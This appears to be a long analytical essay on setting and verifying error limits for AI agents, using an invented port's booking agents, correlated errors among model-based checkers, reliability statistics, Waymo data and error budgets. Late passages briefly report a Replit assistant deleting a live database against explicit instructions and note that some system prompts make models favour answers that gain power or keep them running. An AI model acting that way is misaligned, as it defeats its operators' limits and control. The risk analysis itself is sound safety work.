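Equal shares require the largest firm to be twenty times as careful per run as the smallest. They also reward a firm for splitting into several companies, each with its own allowance.

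Allocating shares by use requires the same care from every firm but, like the drone limits per flight hour, lets total harm grow with traffic. If the number of runs doubled, the regulator would have to halve the rate to keep total harm the same, and established firms would object to having to become more careful because newcomers had arrived. A firm could also increase its share by splitting one booking task into three runs, so the regulator needs to define a run.

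Amsterdam's Schiphol airport has a single cap that covers all its users. According to ILT, the Dutch transport inspectorate, the rules on risk to people on the ground combine building restrictions around the airport with a limit on "total risk weight", which takes account of the number of flights. ILT reported that the airport stayed within this limit in the 2025 operating year.

The regulator could also let firms trade their shares. Suppose two firms must each prevent one more misconfigured run a year, which would cost the first $10,000 and the second $50,000. If the first prevents two and sells the surplus to the second for $30,000, the port has the same number of misconfigured runs and each firm is $20,000 better off.

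The port is equally safe after the sale only if the two firms' errors are equally dangerous. If the conditional harm rate is 0.3 for the seller's agents and 0.8 for the buyer's, moving a misconfigured run from the seller to the buyer multiplies its expected harm by about 2.7. Firms would need to trade expected serious events rather than misconfigured runs, and the regulator would have to approve every firm's estimates.

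Trading can also move risk to firms that can't pay for the damage. *Bankruptcy Risk and the Performance of Tradable Permit Markets*, an economic analysis of environmental permits, finds that firms at risk of bankruptcy demand more permits than they would if financially secure. At the port, the firms least able to compensate anyone could end up with the largest allowances for error.

Dean (1995), in *Marketable risk permits for natural disaster mitigation*, discusses tradable permits as an alternative to uniform building codes. But Huber, in *The Market for Risk*, complained of much talk and "remarkably little action" on trading duties to reduce risk. For agents, the best starting point seems to be a fixed total limit divided among firms in proportion to their use. Trading makes sense only when firms can measure their errors well enough to know what they are selling, and a firm with one misconfigured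 run in 30 years has almost no errors to measure.

### One faulty template in 100,000 runs

The port can reach an average of 3.3 misconfigured runs a year through scattered mistakes or through one mistake copied many times. Suppose that 100,000 of the million runs use the same supplier's template. If scattered mistakes never happened, but the template was wrong for one whole year in 30,000, the average would be

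100,000 / 30,000 ≈ 3.3 misconfigured runs a year

The expected number of serious events would also stay at 0.01 a year, but they would be concentrated in far fewer years. With scattered mistakes, about one year in 100 has a serious event, nearly always a single one, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is practically zero. With the faulty template, only one year in 30,000 has any serious events, but that year has about 300 unless somebody stops the agents.

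A limit on the average rate would treat the two ports alike, and a regulator who counted accident-free years would prefer the port with the template. To protect hauliers from the bad year, the regulator needs a separate limit on large accidents, such as the FN curves used for chemical plants.

It is also implausible that a supplier would get its template wrong only once in 30,000 years. If it did so once a century and took a year to notice, the average would be 1,000 misconfigured runs a year, 300 times the limit. At one mistake a century, the supplier would have to stop the faulty template within about 333 runs, or 29 hours of normal use, to stay within the limit. At one mistake a year, it would have to stop it within three runs. Staged releases help because a new template reaches only a few agents at first. CrowdStrike introduced them after its faulty file crashed millions of computers.

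Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes a nuclear industry definition of common-cause failure that covers two or more components with faults from a shared cause at about the same time. The definition in IEC 61508 also requires the failures to bring down the system. The nuclear definition suits misconfigurations better because it would count the faulty template before anybody was locked out.

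### When two barriers fail together

Copied mistakes also weaken barriers. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that hit its duplicate as well. If each of two similar barriers misses a share *p* of harmful actions, the share that passes both is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

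Suppose the port adds a second filter that, like the first, misses one flood in ten. The other terms stay the same.

| β | Share of floods passing both filters | Allowed misconfigured runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 33 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 6.3 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | 3.3 |

If the filters are independent, adding the second makes the allowance ten times larger, but a β of only 0.1 reduces that larger allowance by almost half. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a page from the functional-safety company exida, reports that IEC 61508 lists β values of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment such as sensors and valves.

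These values are for equipment failures and could be far too low for errors in settings. If a technician types the wrong threshold into the first filter and copies the file to the second, β for that mistake is 1. The FAA asks manufacturers to confirm that failures they treat as independent are independent, taking into account errors in specification, installation and maintenance. The port could make setting errors more independent by having different people write the settings for the two filters from separate instructions.

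### Errors shared by different language models

Many deployers use a second language model to check an agent's actions, and hope that a model from another company will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

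*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong 0.5% of the time. If the less accurate model also made every error the better one makes, both would be wrong 5% of the time. Their error rates alone therefore leave a tenfold uncertainty about how well one model can check the other.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. Suppose the port replaces its filter with a second model, which would miss 10% of floods across all the situations misconfigured agents face. If its misses had the same correlation with the agents' 30% conditional harm rate, the model would pass 21% of the floods that actually occurred. The port could then allow only about 1.6 misconfigured runs per million instead of 3.3. The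 correlation could be higher in practice, since Gorbett and colleagues tested fixed claims and suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

Choosing the checker from a different model family helped little. The researchers also read the models' judgements from their internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Error rates differed so much between models that choosing a more accurate checker usually helped more than choosing a less similar one.

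More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The agreement was stronger among accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

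Adding more checkers gives less protection than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

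*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Forty-eight of the agents' versions passed the entry test. Across a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated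 Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three came from the same model.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This suggests that using a mix of models may not protect against misconfiguration, since they may all receive the same faulty instruction. If the port wrongly tells three different models that they are working on a test copy of the timetable, all three start with the same false information.

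Shared errors can also affect outsiders when firms act separately. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error. Still, applying to more employers helps a misjudged applicant less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

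None of these experiments tested whether different models take the same harmful action when misconfigured in the same way. The port could test this in an isolated trial like the one for the clinics' bot, with the second model checking the agents. It could then estimate the barrier term in the formula directly, as the fraction of floods that the second model passes, without assuming that the two models fail independently.

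## How much evidence shows that a low error rate is met

A limit of 3.3 misconfigured runs per million is useful only if somebody can tell whether the port's haulage firms meet it. A month without a misconfigured run may reflect a low error rate or just luck. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends mainly on its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of being misconfigured, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all set up correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, an analyst rules out any *p* that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

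(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Turned round, it takes about 3/*p* clean trials to show that a rate is below *p*.

| Limit | Clean record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 30,000 runs | 11 days at the port's million runs a year |
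| 3.3 in a million runs | 900,000 runs | 11 months |
| 1 in a million runs | 3 million runs | 3 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one agent, 34 years for 10,000 |

A firm whose true rate is exactly at the limit would still pass such a test one time in 20, and a firm whose rate is below the limit can fail it. To have an 80% chance of completing 900,000 runs without a misconfiguration, the port needs a true rate of about 0.25 per million runs, a thirteenth of the limit.

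One misconfigured run does not prove that the rate is too high, but it means that more runs are needed to show that the rate is acceptable. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of at most one misconfigured run in *n* is approximately (1 + *np*)e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 4.7, compared with about 3 when no runs are misconfigured. The same method works for larger counts.

| Misconfigured runs found | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
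|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17/*n* | 170,000 |

A firm should choose its row before it starts. If it plans 30,000 runs, finds one misconfiguration and then extends the test to 47,000, it gets a second chance to pass. That raises the probability of accepting a rate exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

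In 1993 two papers showed that testing would take impractically long to confirm the failure rates required of software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

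Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from early test results. The failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and a model fitted to those results can predict when the rate will reach the target. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

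Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

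Targets this low are still meaningful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is reasonable. They object that nobody can demonstrate by testing that it is met.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the one-in-a-billion target takes 1.3 years. This exception partly applies to agents. The port could simulate a year of bookings on isolated copies in a few days, provided that software can distinguish many duplicate bookings from a busy morning.

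But simulation speeds up only the measurement of the conditional harm rate. The misconfiguration rate depends on people doing set-up work, which simulation can't speed up. Staff at the company behind the clinics' bots make 400 changes a month. Even if they never made a mistake, it would take them seven and a half months to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 changes, and more than six years to show one below 1 in 10,000.

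### Evidence from before the test

One reply is that a deployer rarely starts from total ignorance. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine earlier evidence with test results. For an observer with no earlier evidence, Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that a program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The simplest way to include earlier evidence is to treat it as worth *b* additional failure-free hours and replace *t*₀ with *b* + *t*₀. A deployer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants a 50% chance that the next million will be failure-free then needs earlier evidence worth 999,000 hours.

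A developer's good track record does not provide that much evidence. If all *n* of its earlier products met a strict target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, so there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in important ways. The calculation does at least make the assumption explicit, so a regulator can ask what justifies the 999,000 hours.

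### Separate barriers with modest targets

Another approach is to combine several components so that no single one has to be extremely reliable. A barrier with a failure probability of 1 in 100, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, takes only 300 clean trials to support. If the port has two such filters and they fail independently, only one flood in 10,000 passes both. Showing this by testing the pair together would take 30,000 simulated floods, so testing the filters separately seems to require far fewer trials.

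Butler and Finelli object that independence is an extremely demanding claim. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours and vote on the answer. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assume independence will understate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The port could check for such overlap by testing the second filter only on floods that the first had missed. But if the first misses one flood in 100, collecting 300 misses would take 30,000 floods, so the port would no longer save any tests.

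Separate targets therefore work best when something other than testing supports the assumption of independence. Such support is more plausible for a cap on bookings per hour than for two language models that read the same instructions.

### Staged release

Deployers can also gather evidence from real use, keeping exposure small until the record is long. After *n* clean runs the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so a further *n*/10 runs should produce at most 0.3 failures on average. A deployer that adds 10% to its total at each stage needs 73 stages to get from 1,000 clean runs to a million. Doubling the total at each stage takes only ten stages, but each could then produce up to three failures on average.

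The drawback of staged release is that outsiders become test subjects. Unlike passengers on a test flight, who know what they have agreed to, the clinic's patients do not know that they are in stage four. Staged release is easier to justify if a hard limit keeps the first failure small and each stage lasts long enough for delayed harm to appear.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are the best test of these ideas because they have driven many miles on public roads and their harms are easy to define. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. Those drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving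 day and night at 25 miles per hour.

The figure is a minimum. Cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer. The mileage also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million death-free miles would be enough. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence arrives.

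Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and mileage, except for the expected number of deaths, which is based on the 2013 national rate.

| Harm | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers |
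|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Serious injury or death, Atlanta only | 0 | about 2 |
| Death | No separate figure | about 3 |

The evidence is strong for injuries. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.8, less than a seventh of the 58 serious crashes expected. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

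There is not enough data to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. With only about three deaths expected, even having none would fall just short of the usual standard of proof, and a single death would raise the distance needed to meet that standard to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Its serious-injury category combines deaths with other serious injuries.

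A total can also be conclusive when the data for some of its parts are not. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound on its rate there is still 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. It also had none in Los Angeles over 67 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.045, below the human rate of 0.15. The comparison doesn't cover freeways or snow.

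An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main finding. It examined about 50 million of these miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because companies must report crashes but not miles.

### What breaks the calculation for agents

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and an agent's runs often share a template, a model or an instruction. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, treat repeated outputs as independent only once the prompts are given. If the prompt itself is wrong, every run that uses it starts with the same mistake. Survey statisticians handle such groups by calculating an effective number of trials:

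*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. Suppose 30 firms each complete 1,000 clean runs. If every run in a firm has the same settings, ρ is 1 and the 30,000 runs count as only 30. The upper bound is then 10%, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that independent runs would give. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the 30,000 runs count as about 2,700, for a bound of roughly 1 in 900. The correlation can't be estimated from a clean record, because it becomes visible only when failures occur together.

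Updates also make a low error rate harder to show. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair could do. A cautious analyst would therefore restart the count after every change. A deployer that completes 30,000 runs a month and receives a new model every month could then never show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for any version. Waymo pools its miles across software releases to get enough data to judge whether its service has been safer than human drivers so far. It relies on a separate assessment for each new release.

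For agents, a change should reset only the records it affects. A new model can immediately change the conditional harm rate, so the record for that rate should start again. The misconfiguration rate depends mostly on the staff and the set-up page, so its record can continue under a new model if the settings stay the same. That record should restart when the deployer redesigns the page.

Test results also carry over to real use only if the tests resemble it. Raj and colleagues report that in February 2026, leading models solved about 77% of the problems in SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repair tasks, but 36% in a version that its maintainers keep updating. The failure rate was nearly three times as high on the updated version (64% versus 23%), even though both sets test software repair. More runs on the old tasks would have made the 23% estimate more precise but would not have revealed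 the higher failure rate.

### Correcting for missed events

A count of zero may mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed, as when Anthropic's first review missed an incident. If a search finds a share *d* of the events, the corrected count is

events found / *d*

Road safety researchers routinely correct for unreported crashes. About 32% of injury crashes among human drivers never reach the police, so Waymo divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The correction is uncertain because, as Waymo notes, the national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit its cities, and a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate.

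When auditors find no misconfigurations in *n* runs, dividing the observed rate by *d*, the share they detect, still gives zero, but the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). If auditors detect half of all misconfigurations, 30,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000.

A deployer can measure *d* by planting mistakes. Suppose it secretly misconfigures 30 isolated test runs and the auditors catch every mistake. The rule of three also applies here, so they probably miss no more than 10%, and the bound on the real runs becomes about 1 in 9,000. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overestimate the share of real mistakes that the auditors catch.

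Where real misconfigurations are common enough, two separate searches can also be used to estimate how many go undetected. If the first search finds 20, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists, then the first found ten of the second's 15. This suggests that the first search finds two-thirds of all misconfigurations, so the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different misconfigurations, which leaves about five undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same kinds of misconfiguration.

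Neither method corrects for logs that nobody searched. Those runs should come out of *n*, because the auditors have learned nothing about them.

### Extrapolating from small samples

Statistical extrapolation may help estimate conditional harm rates that are too low to observe directly. A request can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if every answer seen so far was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each request in a test set, ranks the requests by it, and studies how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

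An invented example shows the pattern they rely on. A calendar bot gets 1,000 requests, ranked by how likely each is to make it delete the wrong appointment. The request at the top 1% mark has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance, and the worst has a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 halves the exponent, from −6 to −3. If this continues, the chance will be about 3% (10⁻¹·⁵) for the worst request in 10,000 and about 18% (10⁻⁰·⁷⁵) for the worst in 100,000. A bot that looked safe in testing would then meet a request in normal use that often makes it fail.

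Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

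The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer uses to adapt a model to a job. This is closer to misconfiguration, since some prompts make a model more likely to choose an answer that gives it power or keeps it running. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and may act differently when editing a real calendar.

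A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is tolerable as a warning, but much less so as a basis for certifying that an agent meets a low error rate. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests resemble the test requests, and they checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They fit each line to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope.

Later methods try to observe the rare behaviour with fewer samples. One is importance sampling, in which researchers sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely from the altered model, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers and identifies the main difficulty as building an altered model that misbehaves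 in the same ways as the original. If the altered model never produces some kind of harm, the estimate will leave that harm out.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second model. They pause the original model partway through its answers and spend more of the remaining effort on the answers that seem likely to go wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead guides the search through the model's internal activity, because text cannot be changed in small steps.

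Producing realistic examples of rare misbehaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate them. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling until some real examples appear and then training on those. This baseline is least practical for the rarest behaviour, because finding the first example may take millions of samples.

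The estimates also depend on the requests an agent receives. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. A supplier's figure for its own test requests may therefore be far from the rate at a clinic, even if the supplier calculated it correctly.

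## Running an error budget when other people bear the harm

Agents keep failing after deployment, even under a well-supported limit, so somebody has to decide how many failures are enough to stop them. Companies that run large online services make this kind of decision with an error budget, a method that Google's site reliability engineers developed.

### How Google's error budget works

The engineers first choose something to measure, such as the share of requests that a service answers correctly. They then set a target for it, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* calls an SLO. The budget is the number of failures that the target leaves room for. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, takes a mobile game with a target of 99.9%. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, the budget is

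(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 failures

The budget settles a standing dispute inside the company, where managers judge developers on how quickly they release new features and reliability engineers on how seldom the service breaks. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes an arrangement in which product managers set the target, a monitoring system measures performance, and developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Since changes trigger most of Google's outages, the halt removes the main source of new failures. Thurgood adds that the halt is not a punishment.

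Engineers also watch how fast a service uses its budget. The burn rate is the share of requests that fail divided by the share allowed to fail. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 14.4, which uses 2% of the budget in that hour.

Suppose the port's booking website has the same target and receives a million requests in 30 days, or about 1,390 an hour. A new release makes 2% of them fail. The burn rate is 20, so the budget would be gone in 36 hours. If nothing had failed earlier, the hourly average passes the threshold after 43 minutes, when 20 requests have failed. The engineers then have about 35 hours left to undo the release. A fault that broke only 0.3% of requests would never trigger this alarm, but it would empty the budget in ten days. Google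 therefore adds slower alarms, one of which opens a repair ticket when a tenth of the budget has been used in three days.

### Why outsiders need something different

Google sets its targets by asking how much risk "the business is willing to bear". In its example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would add $900 (0.09%) in revenue. The improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. Like the deployer that counts only its own money, this calculation leaves out outsiders' losses. A team that has trouble launching new features may also loosen its target. Google treats safety-critical systems separately because their designers usually set the tolerable risk when they define the product.

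An error budget also counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Google's engineers do distinguish between failures when deciding how to respond. In their example of an address-book application, they would quickly fix a fault that stopped profile pictures from loading, but would consider taking the whole service down if one user could see another's private contacts. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the error-budget formula to AI agents almost unchanged, so acting on invented facts, breaching policy, exceeding the agent's permitted scope and overrunning costs all count against the same budget. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a month, of which 999,990 are harmless look-ups and ten delete records. If all ten deletions are wrong, they use only 1% of the budget, because a 99.9% target allows 1,000 failures.

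Weighting failures by severity helps only if the weights are realistic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights each breach of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so four mild breaches count as much as one severe one. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score rather than weighing it against other qualities, because an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

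The third difficulty is that Google intends its teams to use most of the allowance. It treats an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", since reliability beyond the target costs money and slows new features. Its engineers deliberately took an internal service called Chubby offline because it had been so reliable that other teams had come to depend on it too heavily. This is reasonable when the people affected are colleagues, but it would not be acceptable for a port to lock out hauliers because it had some allowance left in December.

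Telukunta and colleagues propose widening an agent's autonomy while plenty of its error budget remains and narrowing it as the budget runs down. Narrowing makes sense, but widening is riskier because a month with few errors may be luck, and a good record with narrow permissions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with wide ones.

Warnings based on how fast the budget is being used also depend on frequent failures. With ten requests an hour and a target of 99.9%, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Google concedes that if the request was valuable and nobody can repeat it, the warning comes too late. At a target of 99.999%, a total outage would use up the month's budget in 26 seconds, possibly before the monitoring system took its next measurement. The only defence is to design the service so that a total outage is extremely unlikely.

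### Separate budgets and hard limits

Suppose the port also has an agent that maintains the booking system all 30 haulage firms depend on. The agent adds capacity before busy mornings, changes settings and clears out old records. A mistake by this agent can affect every firm at once.

The port can start by sorting the possible failures by severity and by whether anybody can undo them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages among the irreversible actions. It also counts scheduling as low-stakes work and anything that affects a person's health as high-stakes, which would put the clinics' calendar bot in both groups. So the port should class each action by the harm it could do there, whatever the type of task. Its budgets might look like this, with invented numbers:

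| Class | Example | Allowance | When the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless misconfiguration | A permission that the agent does not need and has not used | 12 in any 30 days | Staff review how they set the agent up |
| Reversible harm | One firm cannot book for ten minutes | 3 in any 90 days | The agent may only propose changes |
| Serious or irreversible harm | Most firms cannot book for two hours; records are lost for good | None | The port stops this agent and all others with the same settings |

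Setting the allowance to zero does not prevent errors, so the last row also needs hard limits. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out such limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. On live systems, the agent may read data freely, but a person must approve each change, and the software refuses deletions outright. Each approval covers one exact command and expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. The agent can also make only a limited number of changes in a given period. Under these rules, the port's agent could list the old records, but a member of staff would have to delete them.

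A written prohibition is weaker. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

Human approval can also become a formality. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a month, staff would have to approve about 100 every working day, and they may soon approve them without checking them, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings. The port could let the agent make small changes without approval if they affect only one firm and software can reverse them automatically, and require human approval for changes that affect several firms.

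### Harmless misconfigurations as early warnings

In the calculation for the port's booking agents, about one in 333 misconfigured runs led to a serious event, so counting only serious events discards nearly all the evidence.

Google learned the value of such evidence from a 2021 outage, which two of its engineers describe in an article for USENIX, a computing association. Google has a tool that automatically reduces a program's quota of computing resources if the program consistently uses less than its quota. Wrong data led the tool to set a quota far below what a critical service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anybody. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. The engineers call such a waiting period a hazard state, in which no loss has occurred yet but the fault will cause one under the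 wrong conditions. A daily comparison of pending quotas with independently measured use would have given Google weeks to act.

Burn rates work well for this class because the events are common. If the port's staff usually find two harmless misconfigurations a week in the maintenance agent but find eight one week, that week's burn rate is nearly 3. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one week in 900. Perhaps a new template contains an error, or a new employee has misunderstood the set-up page. The port can look for the cause before any haulier notices.

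### Stopping and restarting

Thurgood's budget covers the preceding four weeks, so a team cannot save up unused failures. A regulator should keep that feature. If the port could carry over its allowance of three reversible failures per 90 days, then after three years without one it could lock out firms 36 times in one week without exceeding the average. A moving window is also safer than the quarterly budgets in *Embracing Risk*, under which the port could have three failures in the last week of March and three more in the first week of April and stay within its allowance.

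Google's halt stops new releases but keeps the service running, which is sensible for a game whose last version worked but too narrow for agents. An agent with a wrong permission is dangerous while it runs, so a halt adapted for agents has to stop the agent or remove the permission. Stopping the agent can also do harm if nobody then adds capacity before a busy morning. The second row of the table therefore lets the agent keep proposing changes, which staff can carry out by hand.

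The restart rule needs a larger change. Under Thurgood's policy, releases resume when the service is back within its target. The team must work on reliability if its own mistake caused the service to exceed its error budget, but releases can resume before anyone finds the fault, because the budget recovers as old failures drop out of the four-week window. Before restarting an agent, the port should have to identify the wrong setting, correct it, and search its other agents for the same mistake. It should then reproduce that mistake in an isolated copy to check that the new safeguard catches it.

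Thurgood also lets a team continue with new features if another team's service caused the outage and that team has halted its own releases. This is fair between teams in one company, but a haulier whose lorry is stuck at the gate is delayed whichever team was responsible. The agent should therefore stay stopped until somebody has removed the cause.

Letting a port restart once it has dealt with the cause also makes false alarms less disruptive. A port exactly at its limit of 3.3 misconfigured runs a year would have four or more in about 42% of years by chance. If the fourth brought a fixed three-month ban, ports with acceptable error rates would often be banned. If the ban ends when the cause is dealt with, an isolated slip might stop a port for only a day or two.

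### Counting errors can encourage people to hide them

Any stop rule gives the operator a reason not to report failures. Suppose a stop would cost a haulage firm $50,000, and an unreported failure has a 10% chance of discovery. A firm minimizing its expected costs will report the failure only if discovery would cost it more than $500,000.

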